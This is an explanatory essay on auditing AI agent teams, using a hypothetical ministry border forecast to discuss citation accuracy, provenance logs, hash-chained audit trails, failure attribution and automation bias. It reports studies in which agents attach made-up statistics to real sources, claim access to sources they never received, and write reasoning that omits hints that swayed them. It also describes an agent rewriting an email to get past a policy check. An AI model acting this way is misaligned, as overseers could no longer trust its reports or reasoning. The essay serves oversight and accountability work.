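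Analysts must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its age, access, motives or possible deception. ICD 206 strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary statement on the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. An analyst who had to write that statement about the three press reports would have had a good reason to compare them, but a hurried team can leave the statement out.

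Some of the provisions would make a later inquiry harder. If a source may change or disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. For an assessment with a stated time horizon, however, the period is that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter. Taken literally, this would let a team discard its source records for a 30-day forecast after 30 days, although the drafters probably had long-range estimates in mind. In a crisis, an agency may also publish a paper without its sources and reissue it with them within 30 days, by which time the border forecast would have expired.

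The citations also leave out searches that found nothing. ICD 206 allows extra references for background, but not merely to show how widely the analysts looked. A team that wants to record that its gatherer searched the labour press and found nothing has to do so elsewhere.

In December 2024 ODNI added rules for open sources and AI in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01). Federal News Network reported that the new standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. According to a guide by Pangea Research, the older version did not mention AI. The new one requires analysts to cite AI tools in enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. For a generative model, the guide lists the model version, the prompt and any system-level instructions as details to cite, since changing any of them can change the output.

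The standard also covers data providers that are not the original source. Citations to their data should include who owns or created it, where it is hosted and what changes anyone has made to it. An evidence gatherer that returns summaries plays much the same role as these providers, so a careful team would apply this rule to its own agents.

Pangea Research explains the AI rules by comparing a model to a human source. The model's training data corresponds to the source's access, its accuracy rate to the source's reliability, and its known failures to the source's limitations. The comparison is useful for judging a tool in general, but an error rate does not establish whether officials promised to keep the crossing open. Analysts should therefore cite the drafting model in addition to the press report, never instead of it. A team of agents needs more than one model citation, because the decomposer's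 instructions may have shaped the forecast as much as the drafting model's instructions did.

### What agent systems record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes three kinds of links in a provenance graph, which are those the software logs as they happen, those a person or model infers afterwards, and those the agent itself declares. In the border case, the software can log that the drafting model opened report A, but someone has to compare the texts to infer that report A copied the agency item. The citation in the draft is only declared. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because a model can cite a passage that it did not use or that does not support the claim.

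A more detailed log cannot show whether a source supports a claim or whether the answer would have been different without that source. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers of agent teams to keep the log at the level of individual steps. They would spend the rest of the budget on making it possible to replay runs with something changed, and on an agreed procedure for people to judge whether a source supports a claim. That seems right for a ministry too, where storing every word the agents produced might look thorough but leave the hardest questions unanswered.

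Existing systems each cover part of the chain from a claim to its evidence. Tools for monitoring agents record events such as searches, tool calls and messages. Citation checkers link claims to retrieved documents, but mostly do not cover information from other tools, memory or other agents. Security systems track whether untrusted text affects a sensitive action, but often do not assess whether evidence supports a claim. Few systems combine these functions, and none of the benchmarks in the survey tests the complete chain. The survey also found few reports of protecting the records from later alteration.

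Memory is a particular weakness because some agents keep notes from one job to the next. A gatherer might assume, from an earlier assignment, that the customs union never strikes. Every memory system that Wang and colleagues reviewed at least partly supports writing and retrieving such notes, but none fully supports handling conflicts between notes or checking them against evidence. Unless a ministry can trace a remembered fact to a document, it would do better to give the gatherer an empty memory for each question.

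The survey started from fifteen chosen works and followed citations outwards, and no second person independently checked the coding. It may therefore have missed a system that does all of this.

### How often citations hold up

Researchers have measured how often AI research agents' citations support their claims, with results ranging from 7% to 94%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted. Suppose a report makes 60 claims that need a citation, but cites sources for only 30, and 27 of those citations support their claims. Then 90% of the citations support their claims, but only 45% of the claims that need a citation have one that supports them. Researchers call the second figure citation recall, and it is more relevant to a lead who has to answer for the whole report.

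*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured recall in three leading open-source research systems, each a team of agents, and found 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. At AI-Q's rate, about 25 of the border report's 60 claims would lack adequate support. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the source documents, a fault that a programmer could presumably fix. More seriously, the small model behind TrajectoryKit repeatedly attached made-up statistics to real sources. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of quality, so a reader could not have told from their apparent quality whether their claims were supported.

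At each stage, the same researchers checked the agent's output against the material it had received. A fault could be an invented fact, a missing or incomplete citation, or reliance on something that had no citation. In AI-Q, extracts copied from a single document were faulty 3.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for summaries of several documents and 70.8% for notes by the agents that worked from this material. A model judged the output, and its verdict exactly matched the human one on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the rates are approximate.

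These rates are a further reason to give the agent that writes the report original extracts instead of another agent's notes. When Hirsch and colleagues did this, the share of claims with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions, and the share of good citations rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the agent not to use uncited information had a similar effect on the share of supported claims. With standard errors of around four points, the gain in supported claims could be partly chance. But passing on extracts takes little extra work and lets the lead read the exact passage next to the claim.

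Most commercial agents produce citations that look convincing. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for the consulting firm PwC in *Cited but Not Verified*. Links from the leading commercial models worked at least 94% of the time and led to a relevant page more than 80% of the time, but the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77% of the time. A lead with 30 seconds per claim might click a link, see an article about the right border crossing and move on. By these figures, a lead who checks this way would accept most of the citations that do not support their claims.

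More searching made the problem worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two models and measured how often the cited page supported the claim:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The researchers attribute this to information overload, in which a model that has read many sources mixes up which fact came from which. The method may exaggerate the effect. If a passage had one citation at the end, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, and a model with more material may write longer passages, which would put more sentences under a single citation. A model also judged the citations, and it counted a claim as a failure if the cited page did not mention it, so some failures will be true statements with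 the wrong link. Even so, a ministry should not take a long list of searches as a sign that the citations are sound.

Other results look better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark of tasks from real users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested and may do better. A ministry can check its own agents with little effort by drawing 20 claims at random from their reports and having someone read the sources.

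### What the model already knew

A language model can write down much of what it learned from its training text without looking anything up, so an agent team that logs every search still has a source it does not log. If the border draft mentions that the crossing closed for two days in 2019, the drafting model may have learned this in training and found a citation for it afterwards. The log would not show whether the model learned the fact in training or from the cited page. The trace sources listed in the survey by Wang and colleagues include instructions, searches, tools, memory and messages between agents, but not training data, because training ends before the run begins.

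The removal experiment can help show whether a claim came from the documents. If the agent still makes the claim after the team removes every document that contains it, the claim probably came from the model's training or was a guess. Hirsch and colleagues' method would count such a claim as a hallucination even if it was true, because nothing the agent had received supported it. That strictness is sensible for signed assessments, because without a document a reader cannot tell a correctly recalled fact from an invented one like those in Dimyanoglu's test.

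Readers can rely on a claim that the cited page supports, even if the model wrote the claim first and added the citation afterwards. False corroboration is a greater danger. Suppose the drafting model learned from old news stories that the customs union never strikes, and the gatherer then finds an article that repeats those stories. The article appears to confirm what the model expected, but both come from the same stories. A provenance graph would show only the article, so it would not reveal the shared origin.

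Pangea Research suggests that analysts should cite a model's training data as they would describe a human source's access. In practice, an analyst can usually report the model's version and approximate training cutoff date, but not which texts it learned from. The cutoff date still helps the lead spot claims that may be outdated.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In the terms of Wang and colleagues, this text is a declared link, because the model produces it just as it produces the draft. If the drafting model writes that it gave most weight to the officials' promises, the lead has only the model's own account of what drove the forecast, even though the text looks like an ideal provenance record.

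Researchers test such declarations by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not a sign that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

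*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with its user. If the lead had written "I expect it to stay open" in the drafting instructions and this had lowered the estimate, the reasoning might well have left out the remark.

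These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, some methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict. The finding that models often fail to mention an influence is much more secure than any particular rate.

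By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which examines this gap, also cites evidence from models' internal activity that some settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if they hadn't. A team should therefore keep the preliminary reasoning as well as the answer, so that the lead can look there for things to investigate, but shouldn't assume it is a reliable account of how the model reached its answer.

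Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarises, think this is too pessimistic. They hold that written reasoning can be very informative for people monitoring a model even if it does not mirror the computation exactly. A test on logic puzzles gives them some support, since DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time. But it acknowledged fewer than 2% of helpful hints, and a team lead's passing remark about the likely answer would look like a helpful hint.

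A better reply for an analytic team is that the lead can check the stated reasons against the sources. If the drafting model writes that three reports independently confirm the promise, the lead can open all three and find that two are copies. The statement is wrong whether or not the forecast was based on it. Human analysts do not always know what led them to a conclusion either, and their readers assess the evidence they offer. Similarly, the lead can defend a claim to the minister by citing a source that supports it, without knowing what happened inside the model.

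Some steps can be made transparent by design. If a program combines the three risks into the 20% forecast, the calculation shown is the one that produced the figure. This transparency does not extend to the risks themselves, which came from a model's judgement.

Checking the stated reasons is good at catching false claims but much weaker at catching one-sided selection of evidence. A model that has picked up that the lead expects the crossing to stay open can search the evidence folder for everything that favours that outcome and cite it accurately, so every citation would pass. To detect this, the team could run the drafting model twice on the same evidence, telling it once that the lead expects the crossing to stay open and once that the lead expects it to close. If the two drafts are equally well sourced but reach opposite conclusions, the lead's expectation rather than the evidence decided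 the forecast.

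## Audit trails and finding who caused an error

A ministry can repeat a run after a bad forecast only if it kept the instructions and evidence that each agent received. These belong in the audit trail, the time-ordered record of what each agent and person did. After the strike on day 12, the minister's staff would use this record to check whether everyone had followed the ministry's rules. They would also try to find which agent, step or person caused the faulty judgement, a task called error attribution. Good records make checking compliance fairly easy, but error attribution is hard even with a perfect log.

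### What the record must contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a system must meet before an investigator can reach a defensible verdict on something it did. They write the verdict as

*V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)*

and each part depends on one of the conditions:

| Part of the verdict | Condition | What the border log would need |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the action | Action recoverability | Enough detail to reconstruct each search, handoff and edit |
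| *c*, its context | Lifecycle coverage | The surrounding stages, including retries, refusals and approvals |
| *ν*, comply or violate | Policy checkability | Every fact that the ministry's rules refer to |
| *r*, who was responsible | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the agent back to the person who set the task |
| *σ*, protection of the record | Evidence integrity | A way to detect later changes |

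A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If the log listed all 200 of the gatherer's searches without the search terms, an investigator would know little more than that the searches took place. Nian and colleagues illustrate missing context with an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent acted properly or kept trying until something got past the check.

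Gaps in a log are also ambiguous. If the border log has no entry for an adversarial review, either nobody ran one or the software failed to record it. The software can remove most of this doubt by writing a marker at the start and end of every stage.

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They call a system accountable if someone can determine whether it complied and assign responsibility if it did not. The claim is too strong if accountability means a duty to explain, because the minister can demand an explanation from the lead whether or not a log exists. But without a log, the minister cannot check the explanation, and the lead cannot disprove a false accusation.

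### How one missing field defeats a rule

Suppose the ministry has a rule that nobody may drop a sub-question without the lead's approval. Suppose also that the decomposer first listed four sub-questions, including one on labour disputes, and then replaced the list with a shorter one:

| Time | Actor | Action | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Decomposer | Created list | Security, politics, technical faults, labour |
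| 09:04 | Decomposer | Replaced list | Security, politics, technical faults |
| 09:05 | Evidence gatherer | Began search | Three sub-questions |

An investigator can see what the decomposer dropped and when, but not whether the lead approved it, because the log has no field for approvals. The result is therefore neither "comply" nor "violate" but undecidable, which Nian and colleagues write as ⊥. In their notation, a rule *π* requires a set of fields *F(π)*. If any field in *F(π)* is missing from every relevant entry in the record *L*, then

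*π(L) = ⊥*

Adding many more entries of the same kind to the audit trail would not help. If the lead insisted that the longer list never appeared on screen, and the engineer who maintains the decomposer insisted that the lead clicked "accept", the minister still could not tell who was right.

An "approved by" field would show whether a required approval was missing if the software filled it in every time. The entry "nobody" would show a violation, whereas a blank might only mean that the software had not checked. A ministry should therefore write its rules first and then design a log with every field needed to check whether they were followed.

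This works only for rules that a program can check from the log, which Nian and colleagues call structural policies. A program can't check from the log whether the sub-questions cover every plausible cause of closure. If the decomposer had never generated labour disputes as a possible cause, it would have dropped nothing, and even a perfect log would show full compliance.

### Hash chaining

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone changed the log after the strike. Hash chaining makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64-character fingerprints, but the invented ones here have four characters.

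1. The software computes the fingerprint of the 09:02 entry and gets 7c1e.
2. It adds 7c1e to the 09:04 entry, computes the fingerprint of the combined text and gets b04a, which goes into the next entry.

If someone later deletes "labour" from the 09:02 entry, its fingerprint might become 29d5, which does not match the 7c1e stored in the 09:04 entry. The forger could change the stored value too, but then the 09:04 entry's fingerprint would no longer be b04a, and the mismatch would move to the next entry in the chain.

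A forger who controls the whole log can recompute every fingerprint, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. Someone outside the team, such as the minister's office, should therefore keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. Nian and colleagues rate digital signatures as stronger than hash chaining alone, because an outsider can verify a signed record without trusting the system that produced it.

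An intact chain shows that the entries have not changed since the software added them, but not that they were true. If the gatherer logged "searched the labour press, found nothing" without searching, the chain would preserve a false statement, so the search software should write that entry itself. Signing the log after the strike would also be too late, because someone could already have altered it.

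### What good records cost

Protected records add little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs, applies the rules and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. A border run with 500 tool calls would take about four seconds longer. The checkpoint also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

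The ministry would also have to store the log, pay someone to read it, and guard it closely, because anyone who obtained it could see what the ministry wants to know and where it looks. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-protection rules that require keeping as little personal data as possible. All their evidence comes from tools they developed themselves, and they have not yet taken a deployed system through a complete audit.

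The checkpoint recorded which agent made each call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it, a gap that matters for accountability.

### How the person's instruction gets lost

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chain from a person's request to a tool call breaks. The agent in charge summarises the person's task and gives another agent only part of it. The second agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the person. Whoever runs the tool can see that the request came from a legitimate system but cannot connect it to anything a person asked for.

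Suppose the minister asked whether the crossing would close to freight. The lead might shorten this to "closure", the decomposer might turn part of it into a sub-question about political relations, and the gatherer might search a news archive for "border officials statement". The archive's log would show only a search from the ministry's account, without the original question about freight or the lead's involvement.

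The ministry could give the original question a reference number and have the software attach that number to every handoff, along with the exact text each agent sent and received. An investigator could then find the step where "freight" disappeared. The gatherer would not have to see the original question, so the team could still keep the gatherer blind to the favoured answer.

The software should fill in these fields because agents do it unreliably. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), the information needed to identify a source survived in full in only 178 of 840 cases (21%) as agents passed work along. The study also looked for agents that claimed access to an original source when they had received only another agent's handoff. If the border team's drafting model made that error, the lead might believe the model had checked the press reports itself.

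Signed delegation records could prove who authorised a task. *HDP* (2026) proposes a protocol that cryptographically ties a person's authorisation to the chain of handoffs that follows. It cites an index in which only one of thirty deployed agent systems signed its requests. *AI Identity* (2026) found that the technical proposals for proving who authorised an action several handoffs away were not yet ready for production. Even a perfect signature would not prove that the gatherer's search still served the purpose of the task the lead had authorised.

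*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "liability firebreaks", points in a long delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. Accepting liability makes sense only if a company takes responsibility for the agent, since the agent has nothing to lose. Stopping to ask is more practical. If the decomposer had to ask the lead before dropping a sub-question, the lead's answer would also supply the missing approval entry.

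### Recovering authorship from the final text

Text often gets separated from its log, for instance when someone pastes a paragraph into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for such cases, implicit execution tracing, which lets an auditor estimate from the text alone which agent wrote which passage.

The method is a form of watermarking. A language model picks each token from many candidates with different probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that makes some candidates slightly more likely and others slightly less so. A reader would not notice the difference, but it can be detected with the key over several dozen tokens. The auditor, who has all the keys, moves a 64-token window along the text and scores each stretch against every key. A change in the best-matching key probably marks where one agent's passage ends and another's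 begins.

In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8 and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Existing watermarks adapted to the same task were right for 74 to 84%, and language models that had to work out who wrote what without a watermark got less than a third right. The watermark did not significantly change the model's accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems.

Rewriting the text weakens the signal. Accuracy fell by more than five points when the researchers translated the text into Chinese and back, or replaced a tenth of its segments with unmarked text. The method also requires every agent to cooperate, and the researchers did not test it against attempts to remove or forge the marks. Because the method adjusts the model's choices as the model writes, a ministry that rents a model from a commercial provider may be unable to use it.

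The bigger problem for an analytic team is that the method identifies who wrote the words, not who introduced the idea. The drafting model writes most of the border report, so the watermark would point to that model even where it was repeating the gatherer's mistake. The watermark also couldn't show who left out the missing sub-question, because an omission leaves no text to trace.

### Naming the agent and the step at fault

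Someone with a complete log still has to work out which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. They define a decisive error with a thought experiment in which an investigator replaces one agent's action with a correct one and lets the later steps adjust. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the error is decisive when

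*Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0*

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and discussed those until they agreed.

GPT-4o did much worse. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was better at finding the right step when it read one step at a time, but even then it succeeded only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On logs of 93 steps or more, its accuracy was close to zero. It did better at finding patterns across many failures. In one system, all three reading methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A ministry might therefore learn more from reviewing 50 failed runs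 together than from investigating one.

Finding the agent responsible for an error is much harder when the log leaves out the agents' names. *When Only the Final Text Survives* repeated the Who&When test without names and reports accuracy of 0 to 4% in identifying the responsible agent, compared with 54% for logs with names. Implicit execution tracing raised accuracy without names to between 21.5 and 24.5%. However, the paper's results for logs with names are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for GPT-4o, although the paper lists a small Llama model as the judge. Part of the drop from 54% may therefore come from using a weaker judge.

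The benchmark's definition is hard to apply to the border case because it requires a clear failure, and a 20% forecast does not fail just because the crossing closes. The ministry would have to define failure differently, for example as a judgement that the evidence does not support. The earliest-error rule would then probably pick out the decomposer, because its list came first. This may help an engineer decide where to start repairs, but it leaves out the duplicated press report and the reviewer that missed both faults. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that every failure has a single fixed cause, and introduces a benchmark that allows for several perspectives.

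### Newer benchmarks and scores

Newer models have made modest progress on Who&When. In *DeFA* (2026), GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max read the logs step by step. They named the right agent 41 to 47% of the time and the right step 22 to 27% of the time, and came within three steps of the right one about 60% of the time. With the same method, GPT-4o had found the right step about 20% of the time when given the correct answer to the original task and about 13% without it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used a small Qwen model to rerun the method of reading the whole log at once, and found that it did no better than guessing from where errors usually occur.

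Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers inserted an error into runs that had originally succeeded and kept those that then failed. They therefore know which step contains the inserted error without having to infer it from the log.

However, inserted errors can leave clues that natural ones do not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied 311 runs with inserted errors from a text-game agent called ALFAgent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step 56 to 59% of the time. A simple word-based classifier found it every time, although it scored each step separately and could not compare steps. The agent's written reasoning also stopped after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models fine-tuned on these runs scored nearly 100%, but lost 31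 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution for single agents on Who&When Pro as nearly saturated, but models may score highly partly because they recognise inserted errors.

Xu and Gao also tested AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 inserted errors and 55 natural ones:

| Method | Inserted errors located | Natural errors located |
|---|---|---|
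| Word-based classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to a ministry because its agents make natural errors, but 55 cases is a small sample. A lead who relied on either language model to find the faulty turn would be wrong nearly half the time.

On a third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to name every faulty agent in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only exact answers counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. An official inquiry that blames every participant could similarly look thorough while failing to separate those who made mistakes from those who did not.

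*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that the TraceElephant benchmark, from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also provides the input each agent received at each step. A ministry should record these inputs too. A log of outputs shows that the drafting model counted three sources, and a log of inputs could also show whether it had received the full press reports, in which it could have spotted the duplicate, or only a summary that hid it.

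### Running it again with one thing changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators cannot tell from a finished log what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to a point during the run, change only the suspected cause and let the agents continue. For example, the ministry could add labour disputes to the decomposer's list and see what the rest of the team produced.

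For this to work, the restored system has to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored copies with identical fingerprints and ran them through a fixed procedure without a language model. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 test states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

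The final results were the same every time, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed it either, and a hash can only be used to check what the software saved.

A commercial model provider may not offer a way to repeat a run exactly, so a ministry would have to compare many runs of each version, as in the experiment that removes sources.

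### Calculating each agent's contribution

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, turn this comparison into a formula. The causal contribution of a party *p* to a harm is

*κ(p) = Pr(harm | the run as it happened) − Pr(harm | the same run with p's part corrected)*

Let the harm be a report with an unsupported judgement. Suppose the ministry repeats the border run 100 times and 90 of the reports contain one. It then corrects one agent at a time and runs each version another 100 times:

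| Agent corrected | Probability of an unsupported judgement | Contribution | Scaled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | – | – |
| Evidence gatherer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Decomposer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 27% |
| Reviewer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 33% |

The contributions add up to 1.5, more than the original probability of 0.9, because the formula counts many runs towards both the gatherer and the reviewer. In those runs, a better version of either one would have been enough to prevent the unsupported judgement. Hu and colleagues require all shares of responsibility to add up to 1, so the ministry divides each contribution by 1.5. With 100 runs per version, the difference between the decomposer and the reviewer could well be due to chance.

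An AI agent cannot answer for its share of an error, so Hu and colleagues assign each component to the people or companies that developed, deployed or maintained it. Suppose a company supplied the gatherer, a ministry engineer wrote the decomposer's instructions and a manager chose the reviewer. Their shares would be 40%, 27% and 33%. If the engineer had configured both the decomposer and the reviewer, the ministry would have to correct both agents in the same run rather than add their separate contributions of 0.4 and 0.5. If that lowered the probability of the error from 0.9 to 0.2, the engineer's contribution would be 0.7.

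Under Hu and colleagues' formula, parties bear responsibility only for harms that a reasonably informed actor in their role could have foreseen. Any responsibility that individual parties do not bear falls to an "institutional layer", meaning bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation. If the gatherer's supplier could not have foreseen the problem, the ministry might take on the supplier's 40%, leaving the engineer with 27% and the manager with 33%. Or the engineer and manager might absorb it, raising their shares to 44% and 56%. Both results satisfy the stated conditions, so the formula does not determine how much responsibility the institution should bear.

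Hu and colleagues also report early experiments in which software predicted from the first part of a run whether an agent would fail. This could help a lead stop a bad run in time, but it does not measure causal contribution, because nobody corrected one party's part to see whether the outcome changed.

### When either fault would have been enough

The formula fails when either of two faults alone would have caused the harm. Suppose the missing labour branch and the double-counted press report were each certain to make the judgement unsupported. If the ministry corrects only the decomposer or only the gatherer, the other's fault keeps the probability at 1. Each contribution is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and all the responsibility falls to the institution. Hu and colleagues have a rule that no party may escape responsibility for a real and foreseeable contribution, but it applies only if the contribution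 is above zero.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one cause and each would have been enough to produce it. A common example is two people who each start a fire in a house, when either fire alone would have burned it down.

One possible repair is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The investigator starts with a run that has no faults, adds the faults one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the probability of harm. If the decomposer's fault is added first, it raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the gatherer's fault adds nothing. In the opposite order, the gatherer's fault causes the whole increase. Each fault therefore gets an average of 0.5.

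The same method works for the three agents above, but the ministry has to know what each fault does alone. Suppose the probability is 0.2 with only the gatherer's fault and 0.1 with only the decomposer's. With only the reviewer's fault it is 0, because a poor reviewer does no harm to a sound draft. It is also 0 with no faults at all. The increases are then:

| Order in which the faults appear | Gatherer adds | Decomposer adds | Reviewer adds |
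|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherer, decomposer, reviewer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gatherer, reviewer, decomposer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Decomposer, gatherer, reviewer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Decomposer, reviewer, gatherer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Reviewer, gatherer, decomposer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reviewer, decomposer, gatherer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The averages add up to 0.9, the probability to be explained. As shares of that total, they are 44%, 28% and 28%. The reviewer's share falls from 33% to 28% because the reviewer's failure matters only when another agent has made a mistake.

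Shapley values take many more runs to calculate. Three agents have eight possible combinations of faults, but ten agents have 1,024, and running each combination 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs. The shares also depend on how the ministry counts agents. If the harm requires faults in both the decomposer and the gatherer, each gets half. If the ministry replaced the gatherer with a searcher and a note-taker, and the harm required faults in all three agents, the decomposer's share would fall to a third even though its own mistake was the same.

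### Why a causal share is not blame

Causal contributions are useful for deciding what to repair. In the worked example, correcting the gatherer alone would prevent two-thirds of the unsupported judgements, so the ministry should probably start there.

These shares are a poor measure of blame. The gatherer has the largest share, but its supplier may have done nothing wrong if the ministry's instructions never mentioned duplicate reports. The engineer behind the decomposer has a smaller share but would deserve more blame if they had ignored a warning that it often missed labour disputes. Foreseeability captures part of this difference, but Hu and colleagues treat it as simply present or absent. The formula also leaves out the pressure on people. The manager who allowed only 30 minutes for the check does not appear in the calculation, because the ministry corrected only the agents.

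The lead is the hardest person to fit into the formula. If the lead had refused to sign, there would have been no report and so no unsupported judgement, which makes the lead's contribution the full 0.9. By that measure, anyone with the power to stop a report would get the highest possible score, however carefully they had read it.

A fairer comparison would replace the lead with a reasonably careful person working to the same deadline. If the probability stayed at 0.9, the lead's own conduct made no difference, but if it fell to 0.4, the lead bears some responsibility. To make this comparison, the ministry would first have to decide what a reasonably careful person would notice in 30 minutes.

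## Automation bias in the human check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgement. The machine output a careful person has already seen partly determines what they notice in a 30-minute check. A lead who starts from a folder of press reports has to form a view, but one who starts from a polished draft marked "reviewed" may spend the half hour confirming the view already in it. Where the bias is strong, the human check becomes a formality even if the team has kept perfect records.

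### Omission, commission and some lookalikes

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the machine did not flag. The border lead made an error of commission by accepting the draft's count of three sources, and an error of omission by not asking about strikes, which no agent had mentioned.

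An article in War on the Rocks would class the missing strikes as a "triage trap", in which AI systems determine which options a commander sees. It separates this from automation bias, which it takes to mean giving the wrong weight to visible options. The distinction is useful because a lead could examine all 60 claims sceptically and still never think of strikes. But "error of omission" also seems fair, because nobody had hidden the possibility and a lead who knew anything about customs officers could have thought of it without help.

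In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the older research on how people work with automated systems. They found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If they are right, a ministry whose main safeguard is telling leads to read carefully would still be exposed to automation bias.

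Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. It appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and practice alone does not prevent it. A lead who has eight reports to sign and never opens a source is complacent even if the draft contains no errors. Parasuraman and Manzey think complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both, so an investigator might struggle to tell which one affected the lead.

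Anchoring is the influence of a first number on later estimates. If the lead would have said 35% unaided but settles on 25% after seeing the draft's 20%, anchoring may be the reason, and a colleague's guess could have had the same effect. Loss of skill happens more slowly: a lead who has gone two years without breaking down a question alone may no longer do it well, and extra time or suspicion would not restore the skill.

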